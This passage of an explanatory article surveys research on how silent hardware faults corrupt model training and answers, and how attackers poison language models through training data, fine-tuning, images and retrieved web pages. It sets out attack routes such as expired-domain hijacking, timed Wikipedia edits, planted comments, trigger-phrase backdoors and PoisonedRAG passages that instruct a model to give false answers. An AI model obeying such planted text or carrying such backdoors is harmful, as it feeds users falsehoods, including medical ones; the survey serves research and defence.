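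Ma and colleagues studied this on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software made healthy machines produce results identical to the last bit, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. The differences were small, with the error in the gradient reaching at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. The training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions, looked the same on both machines, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart.

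Drift does not always make a model less accurate. Ma and colleagues also used the machines to fine-tune an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine, and their answers differed from those models' answers no more than if the training data had been in a different order. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading test, and the model scored 0%, compared with 90.79% for the model from the healthy machine. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. On two other machines, the loss made similar jumps earlier in training and then recovered.

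Researchers who simulate faults can choose where the error goes. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent measurably raised the loss, and errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass. In one test with the smallest model, faults at every step raised the loss from 4.30 to 7.38, faults at one step in ten raised it to 4.77, and faults at one step in a thousand had no measurable effect.

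In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which calculations are most vulnerable and found that the errors that look worst often do not last. Their results depend on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the other token's value the model uses.

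In one experiment, two models of about 130 million parameters were trained while 100,000 numbers at a time were corrupted in 1% of training steps. Faults in the attention values, and in the layers that process the text after attention, caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded as training went on. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, so an engineer watching for jumps would probably miss them, but they left the largest differences at the end of training. Attention turns the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to 1, so even a huge error in a query cannot produce a huge output. Instead, the error makes the model draw on the wrong tokens, and the weights then adjust to that mistake.

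Tyagi and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, with 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Each run simulated a lasting defect in one of 16 GPUs. Depending on the number format, between 57% and 76% of runs ended with normal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the smaller model in bf16, 26.9% of runs crashed and 6.3% finished with perplexity that differed from normal by more than 1%. The 6.3% are more worrying, since nobody can release a model from a crashed run. Some models with near-normal perplexity still did worse at filling in missing names and nouns in passages from children's books.

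These models are all far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the simulated faults were far more frequent than real ones. Large clusters average the gradients from thousands of GPUs, which dilutes a small error, but an infinite error makes the whole average infinite.

### Checkpoints that preserve the error

Restarting a server that is answering questions usually clears a flipped bit from its memory. Restarting a training run is less reliable because the run may have saved the error in the checkpoint it restarts from. The error can be in the weights or in the running averages of past gradients, which checkpoints usually also contain.

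Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, a GPU corrupts the weights at step 10,200, and the loss jumps at step 11,700. The checkpoints from steps 10,500, 11,000 and 11,500 all contain the error. If the team restarts from the latest one, it reloads the corrupted weights. To remove the error, the team has to go back to the checkpoint from step 10,000 and repeat 1,700 steps.

The longer an error goes undetected, the more checkpoints it corrupts. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects the loss about once in 100 steps corrupts about one checkpoint, while one that does so once in 10,000 steps corrupts ten or more.

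Restoring a checkpoint solves the problem only if the checkpoint is older than the first error and the cause has gone. ByteDance's engineers once started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, and the others seemed normal. The checkpoint was probably sound, since a damaged one should have affected every run in much the same way, but a defective GPU kept making new errors. The engineers fixed the problem by taking the suspect machines out of service. The web page *Silent data corruption* recommends restoring a checkpoint and repeating the calculation to see whether the anomaly returns. This is a sensible first test, but it can mislead. ByteDance's third and fourth runs were both clean, so a team that stopped there might have thought the problem was over.

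If engineers catch an error at once, they may not need to return to an old checkpoint. Altenbernd and colleagues' program repeated the latest training step whenever the weights changed by a suspicious amount. For the smallest model, faults had raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the repeats brought it back to 3.50. But they switched the fault off during each repeat, whereas a worn-out GPU may well produce the same error again.

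### Errors while a model is answering

A model does not update its weights while answering questions, so a hardware error usually affects only one answer, or the answers given before someone reloads the weights. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters during 13 standard tests. Average accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and about 5 on tests that required written answers.

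The position of the flipped bit mattered far more than that average suggests. Microsoft's Phi model normally scored 84% on yes-or-no reading questions. Its score fell to 62.8% with flips in the top exponent bit but stayed above 80% with flips in any other position. These tests used fp16. Huang and colleagues found bf16 even more fragile, as one would expect from its wider exponent.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it is in a calculation or a stored weight. A calculation fault happens once, but a damaged weight is used again for every token. On a programming test, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% when a calculation fault occurred while the models were reading the question, and to 38.2% when the fault was in a weight.

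The effect of a fault can depend on when it occurs during generation. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token of the answer. Accuracy barely changed at most positions, but it dropped by up to 10% at two of them. They suspect that these two tokens were numbers in the calculation, where an error changes the result, whereas an error in a word like "the" usually does not.

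### Bit flips that someone causes on purpose

An accidental flip hits a random bit and usually does no harm, but an attacker can choose which bit to flip. In 2025, security researchers at the University of Toronto showed that they could deliberately flip bits in a graphics card's memory, and that a single well-placed flip can destroy an image classifier's accuracy. Their attack broke the model, which is much easier than making a model assert a particular falsehood.

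Language models have sensitive spots too. Some consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped pairs of bits in the routers of one such model while it was translating. In 78.6% of the trials the model picked different experts, and in 47.4% of those at least one word of the translation changed. They warn that an attacker could aim at the router and cause incorrect output without touching the experts' weights. Still, their flips were random and translation quality fell by only about 2%. (An intruder with privileged access to a server has no need of bit flips, because they can edit the weights directly.)

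### False statements or degraded text

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what the errors look like to a reader. They injected over 13 million faults into several models. For two of the models, they sorted wrong answers to school mathematics problems into "distorted" text, such as repeated or meaningless tokens, and "subtly wrong" answers, which read normally. In most settings, the majority were subtly wrong. In one example, a plus sign became a minus sign halfway through a solution and the final answer was wrong. Distorted text appeared in about 1% of outputs after calculation faults and 13.28% after weight faults.

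This count overstates how often hardware errors produce plausible falsehoods. Sun and colleagues compared each answer with the correct solution, not with what the undamaged model would have written, so the subtly wrong answers include the models' ordinary mistakes. On this test the faults reduced accuracy by 3.85% on average. Weight faults, which reduced the two models' accuracy by 13.09% and 9.36%, appear to account for nearly all of that loss, so calculation faults added very few wrong answers of any kind. Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 13.09%, was also the model that produced mostly distorted text after weight faults. Its weight faults involved two flipped bits, which error-correcting memory would normally detect.

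Wen, Ma and colleagues most often got coherent but faulty answers when only a few bits were flipped. But Sun and colleagues measured an average change of just 0.04% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

For a well-known fact, a small numerical error is rarely enough. A model gives each possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If "1969" has a probability of 0.99 and "1968" has 0.005, their scores differ by

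ln(0.99 / 0.005) ≈ 5.3.

An error has to shift the scores by more than that before "1968" becomes the more likely answer, and an error that large will often damage other tokens as well. Where two candidates are nearly tied, as they may be for an obscure chemist's birthday, a tiny error can change which one ranks first. Small hardware errors therefore do the most harm when the top candidates already have similar probabilities, unlike the bug that dropped the most probable token, which did the most harm when one candidate was far ahead.

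Random hardware errors usually do nothing or make the output worse in general, but they can produce a specific false statement. A damaged weight could in principle make a model give everyone the same wrong date, but none of these studies measured how often that happens.

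## Poisoned training data

Random hardware errors seldom make a model assert one particular falsehood. Someone who can add text to the training data is much more likely to make it do so, because training makes a model reproduce patterns in its data. This kind of attack is called data poisoning. It can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Poisoning without a trigger changes the model's answers for everyone who asks about the subject.

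### Routes into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on ten popular datasets and found two ways an attacker could do it.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each team that uses such a list downloads the pictures itself, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and replace the pictures while the captions stay the same. Carlini's team calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60. They also bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and used the incoming requests to count more than 800 downloads that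 an attacker could have poisoned.

Attackers can get false content into training data through Wikipedia, even though its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software visits articles on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before the visit stays in that snapshot after an editor removes it from the live page. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, which would be up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model.

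Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. They did find a great deal of innocent change. Within months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its images differed at least slightly from the originals, and none of the changes they examined looked malicious. A caption that no longer fits its picture is corrupt data whether or not anybody meant harm. (If the list included a hash of each image, a downloader could detect the change.)

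Web comments may be an easier route for text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated comments through an openly published data pipeline. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives

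0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. At that rate an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could manage. The real success rate is probably lower, since Graf's team posted nothing on live sites and many sites block spam. The same analysis ruled out online adverts, because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

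Developers check the data for later training stages more carefully, but they often get it from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but that few people have studied how feasible this is. Users are another source of this data, and *LLM Hypnosis* describes an attack through their feedback.

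Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual example of users corrupting a system. Within a day, users had it posting racist abuse and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is an imperfect example of poisoned training, because some of the worst posts repeated what a user had told it to say. It is unclear how much of the rest Tay had learned.

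### How documents become answers

A single false document normally does very little. Its effect comes from repetition, and from how much other text pushes the opposite way.

Take the sentence "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in", and let p be the probability that the model gives to "1968". When the training program reaches a document that continues with "1968", it raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. When it reaches one that continues with "1969", it lowers the score of "1968" by an amount proportional to p. With k false documents and m true ones mixed evenly through the data, the pushes balance when

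k(1 − p) = mp, which gives p = k / (k + m).

If 250 documents give the wrong year and 100,000 give the right one, 1969, the probability p that the model gives the wrong year is about 0.25%, so almost every user still sees the right one. If 250 documents give a false birthday for an obscure chemist and only 20 give the true one, p is about 93%.

A trigger changes this calculation. Suppose the 250 documents all contain a strange phrase that appears nowhere else. The dataset then has no true examples of what follows that phrase, so m is zero and p keeps rising towards 1. To a first approximation, the other 260 billion tokens in the dataset don't affect p.

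The formula is only a rough guide. A model has no separate score for each sentence, and what it learns from one wording affects others. It might therefore repeat a false claim that has unusual wording when a question resembles that wording, even if true documents outnumber the false ones overall.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Until recently, researchers described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. This makes large models look safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text for an attacker to supply. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch.

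The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team normally trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice their normal amount of text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

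Souly's team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to

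250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The poisoned data made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly's team then checked the result in experiments that used less compute. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number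 of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

This is strong evidence about backdoors that produce gibberish, and fairly good evidence about other simple backdoors. It doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model give false answers about the Moon landing. Gibberish is easy to learn, and nothing else in the training data contradicts it. Commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on poisoning the pretraining of a model above that size.

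Some damage from poisoned training data depends on the model's size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how gibberish and unwanted French in the training data harmed models' predictions of clean text, and found that the harm varied with model size and how far training had progressed.

### Whether false facts need more

The formula suggests that the number of false statements an attacker needs should not stay constant for well-known facts. A dataset twenty times as large will usually contain about twenty times as many true statements about Apollo 11, so an attacker would need twenty times as many false ones to keep the same p. For a subject that hardly anyone writes about, extra data adds few true statements, and a fixed number of false ones might be enough at any dataset size.

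Nobody seems to have repeated Souly's experiment with false facts. The closest evidence comes from Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences between competing companies, such as Citroen over Renault. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tested how often each gave a higher probability to statements favouring the planted side. They set the poison as a share of the data, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the absolute amounts are easy to work out:

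| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in planted preference, in points | Rise left after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

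The effect closely follows the number of poisoned tokens before instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models with 65 million and 709 million parameters shifted nearly equally when trained on about the same number of poisoned tokens, although the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. So the absolute count seems to matter for untriggered claims too, at least for these preferences. But the web has no settled answer on whether Citroen is better than Renault, and few pages compare the two directly, so these preferences are more like the obscure birthday than the Moon landing.

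Zhang and colleagues planted claims that true documents contradict. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. One set of poisoned documents contained 50 false factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. One model with 7 billion parameters later gave users the false answer that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both. Texas is more than 50% larger. The poison totaled 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison, which is more than twice what Souly's team needed for a whole backdoor. Far less might have worked, but Zhang's team tested smaller amounts only for the gibberish attack.

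Poisoned data is a worry in medicine because many medical subjects are obscure and errors can hurt people. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, by adding AI-written medical falsehoods. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026) describes the resulting falsehoods as wrong diagnostic explanations and treatment recommendations. The 0.001% figure is about six times the share needed to poison Souly's largest model, but the two aren't really comparable, since Alber's falsehoods covered medical topics and had no trigger.

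### Implanting a belief by fine-tuning

Researchers can also plant false facts in a finished model by training it a little further, which costs much less than training from scratch. This allows tests on larger models, but it gives the false documents more influence than they would have in training from scratch, because they come last and are mixed with few true ones.

Some false facts are hard to implant. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500.

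Other experiments had far more success. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught false capital cities to eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters. After 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin", the models rated the false capital more likely in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. The results probably differ because the experiments used different facts and different tests. Tian and Rizoiu used very similar training sentences and tested only which of two named cities a model rated more likely.

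They also tested whether the models would use the false fact in a guessing game. A simple program picked a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements instead. A model can evidently repeat a planted sentence almost every time and still rely mostly on what it learned earlier when a question takes another form.

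The poison also caused mistakes with no obvious link to it. Gemma 2 9B picked the right capital in 88.1% of games after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. Choosing the planted city more often explains only about 10 points of that 26-point drop. In the other cases, answers that mixed the true and false capitals often led the program to a third city.

There is little evidence on larger models, and it is not reassuring. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters favour particular public figures. The attack affected a larger proportion of the figures in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones, though the results for that model were noisy.

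### How a false story outlasts its details

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model three times each on the posts, corrected versions of them, and neutral text, then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

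The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the requests did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers included the figure of 183. Others had 133, 18 or 13, so searching for the original number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to find out which caused the false claims. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the wrong number and the correct legal wording never did, although the models often repeated the wrong number. The samples are small and come from one model and one story, but they suggest that an attacker doesn't need a model to memorise an exact sentence, and that a developer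 who looks for exact sentences will miss much of the effect.

### What later training removes

Training after pretraining might remove the effects of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained the models they had poisoned to switch into German for at least 1,700 further steps on clean data. The backdoor, which had worked almost every time, slowly became less reliable. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases and drew no conclusion about why. They didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

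Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. After pretraining, they trained their models on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. False beliefs and a backdoor that made the models repeat their confidential instructions survived at 0.1%. A backdoor meant to make the models comply with dangerous requests did not survive. Its trigger often led the models to produce incoherent text, perhaps because they were too weak to learn such complicated behavior.

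Graf's results for planted preferences are more encouraging, at least for the larger models. Instruction tuning weakened the effect at every model size and dose, but only the two largest models lost most of it at every dose. At the highest dose, they kept under 15% of the effect, while the smallest model kept about 40%. At the lower doses, the smallest model kept more than half.

Zhang's planted beliefs lasted better than Graf's, even though Graf's largest model was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens about a single pair of companies, far more than Zhang's models were trained on for any one comparison. The reason may be that the two teams used different data for the later training, and Graf's was newer. If so, developers could remove many planted opinions without knowing they were there. But an opinion about cars may also be easier to remove than a false fact.

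Further training on clean data may not remove a poisoned model's false claims if the data covers other subjects. Tian and Rizoiu trained one of their poisoned models further on text that left out the affected countries, so nothing in it contradicted the false claims. The model began its answers with a false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 afterwards.

Training on the true capitals corrected the direct answers but didn't always repair the model. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but got only 10.8% of the games right, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements got 88.4% after the same correction. The corrected models got 82.7% when the false statements had appeared alongside the true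 ones, which is closer to what happens on the web. The 10.8% result comes from three runs of one model, so it may not be typical.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which mixing poisoned data with clean data unexpectedly strengthened the poison's effect.

The main experiment by Clarke's team relies on subliminal learning, in which a model can pass on its habits to another model that started from the same weights, through training data unrelated to those habits. The team told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training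 data, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the 5,000 lists still had no effect when the team trained on them alone for the same number of steps. Clarke proposes that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous, since every example contains a request for numbers and a mention of Michael. Training tends to link German with the number task, the more prominent of the two features, so nothing unusual happens in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain requests for numbers without Michael or the hidden influence of German, so they rule out the task as the cause and leave the name.

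A small statistical model captures the idea. If n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The variable q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait with the task and with the name, respectively. Clarke's team used illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at about 0.03.

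The experiments mostly agree with the statistical model. When Clarke's team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, regardless of how much clean data it had. But the statistical model does not explain why the smaller Gemma 3 4B learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

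The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in number lists. In another test, 600 examples gave obsolete bird names from a book of 1838 to a user called Michael. On their own they rarely made Qwen3-8B write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. With 20,000 examples of names from the same book that are still in use, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. (The automated judge that scored the answers was lenient, so the true figure is probably lower.)

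Clarke and colleagues tested poisoned data on a simple program that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The program misread only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%.

The models were small, and almost all the language experiments used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few added weights. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining or with a false fact about the world. The effect doesn't contradict Souly's finding, because the poison in Souly's experiments worked with any amount of clean data. But because of this effect, a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and sees nothing wrong has not shown that the batch is safe.

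### Poisoned images

Image models learn from pictures paired with text, so an attacker who tampers with those pairs can teach a model to link a word to the wrong thing. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a model that matches pictures with captions by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced only images hosted on web domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, they made an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as indecent more than 90% of the time.

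Artists have adopted the same idea as a form of protest. Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, slightly alters a picture before an artist posts it. A person looking at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog, but a generator that trains on it learns to associate the word "dog" with features of something else, such as a cat. Nightshade's developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, and that the damage spread to related words. So few are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one concept, which means that m, in the terms used above, is small.

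Poisoned pictures can also corrupt a model's descriptions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, survey attacks on models that take in pictures and text. In one attack, poisoned training data links images of one concept with another, so the model fluently describes the second when a user shows it the first. A user who can see the picture may well notice the error, but a blind user who relies on the description is less likely to.

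### Who sees the falsehood and who notices it

A falsehood that needs no trigger reaches more people than a backdoor does, because it can appear whenever someone asks about the subject, in every product built on the model. A backdoor affects only people whose prompts contain the trigger, and if the trigger is a random string, hardly anyone will type it by accident.

An attacker can widen a backdoor's reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could put a trigger on their own pages, so that a chatbot which fetches one of them writes gibberish. Using a common word as the trigger would also widen the reach. Clarke's trigger was the name Michael, which many users would include in a message. Souly's team cite an earlier attack that used about 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the phrase were the name of a politician or a medicine, the backdoor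 would work much like a falsehood about that subject that needs no trigger.

A backdoor is harder for developers to detect. Without the trigger, Zhang's models that had learned to write gibberish produced text no different from a clean model's, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. A user can hardly miss gibberish but may believe a fluent falsehood. Even if the user complains, an engineer who asks the same question without the trigger will see the right answer and may dismiss the complaint.

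Falsehoods that appear without a trigger are repeatable, and anyone who knows the subject can spot them. If a popular chatbot told everyone that Apollo 11 landed in 1968, users would complain within hours. A wrong dose for a rare disease could go uncorrected for much longer, since few people ask about it and fewer know the correct dose.

Standard tests are not much help in detecting poisoned models. The medical benchmarks that Alber's team tried did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals lowered one model's score on a broad test of 14,042 questions by only 0.31 points compared with truthful training, a difference that could easily be chance. Direct questions about the planted fact work better, but testers have to think of asking them, and they still miss cases. In one experiment with a smaller amount of poisoned data, two small models each still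 preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Even in those cases, the false capital replaced the true one in 26 of the first model's games and 12 of the second's. That is a small share of the games, but two truthfully trained models differed in this way in at most about three.

Alber's team proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The method doesn't require anyone to know which falsehoods an attacker planted. NYU Langone reports that in a simulation it screened answers almost as fast as the model produced them and caught 91.9% of the malicious content. Its accuracy depends on the database, so it could flag a new treatment as false if nobody has entered it yet.

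## Poisoned web pages, databases and memories read at answer time

Poisoning a model's training data takes patience, because the developer may not train its next model for months and later training may weaken the effect. Planting a falsehood on a page that a chatbot reads while it answers a question can work within a day. The model's weights stay the same, so the false answers usually stop once the page is gone. (A developer may also collect the same page for training later.)

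### How a few passages outweigh millions

To prepare a typical private database for retrieval, software cuts the documents into short passages. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a list too, and the software scores every passage by how well its list matches the question's. One common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

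Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds) and that the question about the year of Apollo 11's landing became (0.8, 0.6). An encyclopedia passage about the whole mission might be (0.6, 0.8), and a planted passage about the landing date (0.8, 0.6). The encyclopedia passage scores

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96,

and the planted one scores

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00.

The planted passage ranks first because it resembles the question most closely. Its score would be nearly the same whether it gave the year as 1968 or 1969.

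The software then copies the top few passages, often five, into the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Web search is similar, but a search engine also considers things like how many other sites link to a page and may pass on only a short snippet.

The model reads only the top-ranked passages, so an attacker needs a large share of those places, not of the whole database. If the model reads k passages and n planted ones outrank all the sound ones, the planted share of its reading is n/k, or all of it once n reaches k. Five planted passages can fill a list of five whether the database holds a thousand other passages or a billion. In training, by contrast, all the true documents about Apollo 11 counteract the false ones.

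### Five passages among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this attack systematically, in *PoisonedRAG*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved passages. They took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. For example, the wrong answer to a question about who runs OpenAI might be Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. For each question, they added to the database five passages supporting the wrong answer, then counted how often the system gave that answer. In the version of the attack shown here, the attacker could not read the database or query the model or the encoder.

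| Question collection | Sound passages in the database | Correct answers before the attack | Planted answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

For a question from Natural Questions, the five planted passages made up about one in 536,000 passages in the database but 96% of what the model read. The size of the database made little difference. When Zou's team used 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

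A planted passage has to rank high and lead the model to give the planted answer, and Zou's team tested these two requirements separately. On Natural Questions, passages that only repeated the question nearly always reached the top five but produced the planted answer just 3% of the time. Passages that stated the falsehood, with nothing added to improve their ranking, produced it 69% of the time. This suggests that someone who knows nothing about retrieval could poison a system fairly often by writing a clear false account of the right subject. Passages that instructed the model to give the false answer worked 62% of the time.

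The attacker doesn't have to guess the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. The attack succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

The near-perfect results depend on a setup that favored the attacker, because the system read five passages and the attacker supplied five. Success fell when the system read more. The main criticism in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The paper proposes an attack that needs only one planted passage per question. Zou's tests also used old models, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and newer ones may be better at weighing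 conflicting sources.

The tests also assumed that the attacker could add passages. Adding them to a company's private database would take an insider or a break-in. Anyone can add a page to the public web, but getting a search engine to return it is much harder.

### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

Attackers can avoid the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches on a question and write a report with sources. On many subjects, these searches keep returning the same pages, so running more of them may do little to dilute a bad page.

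The Cornell team asked three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

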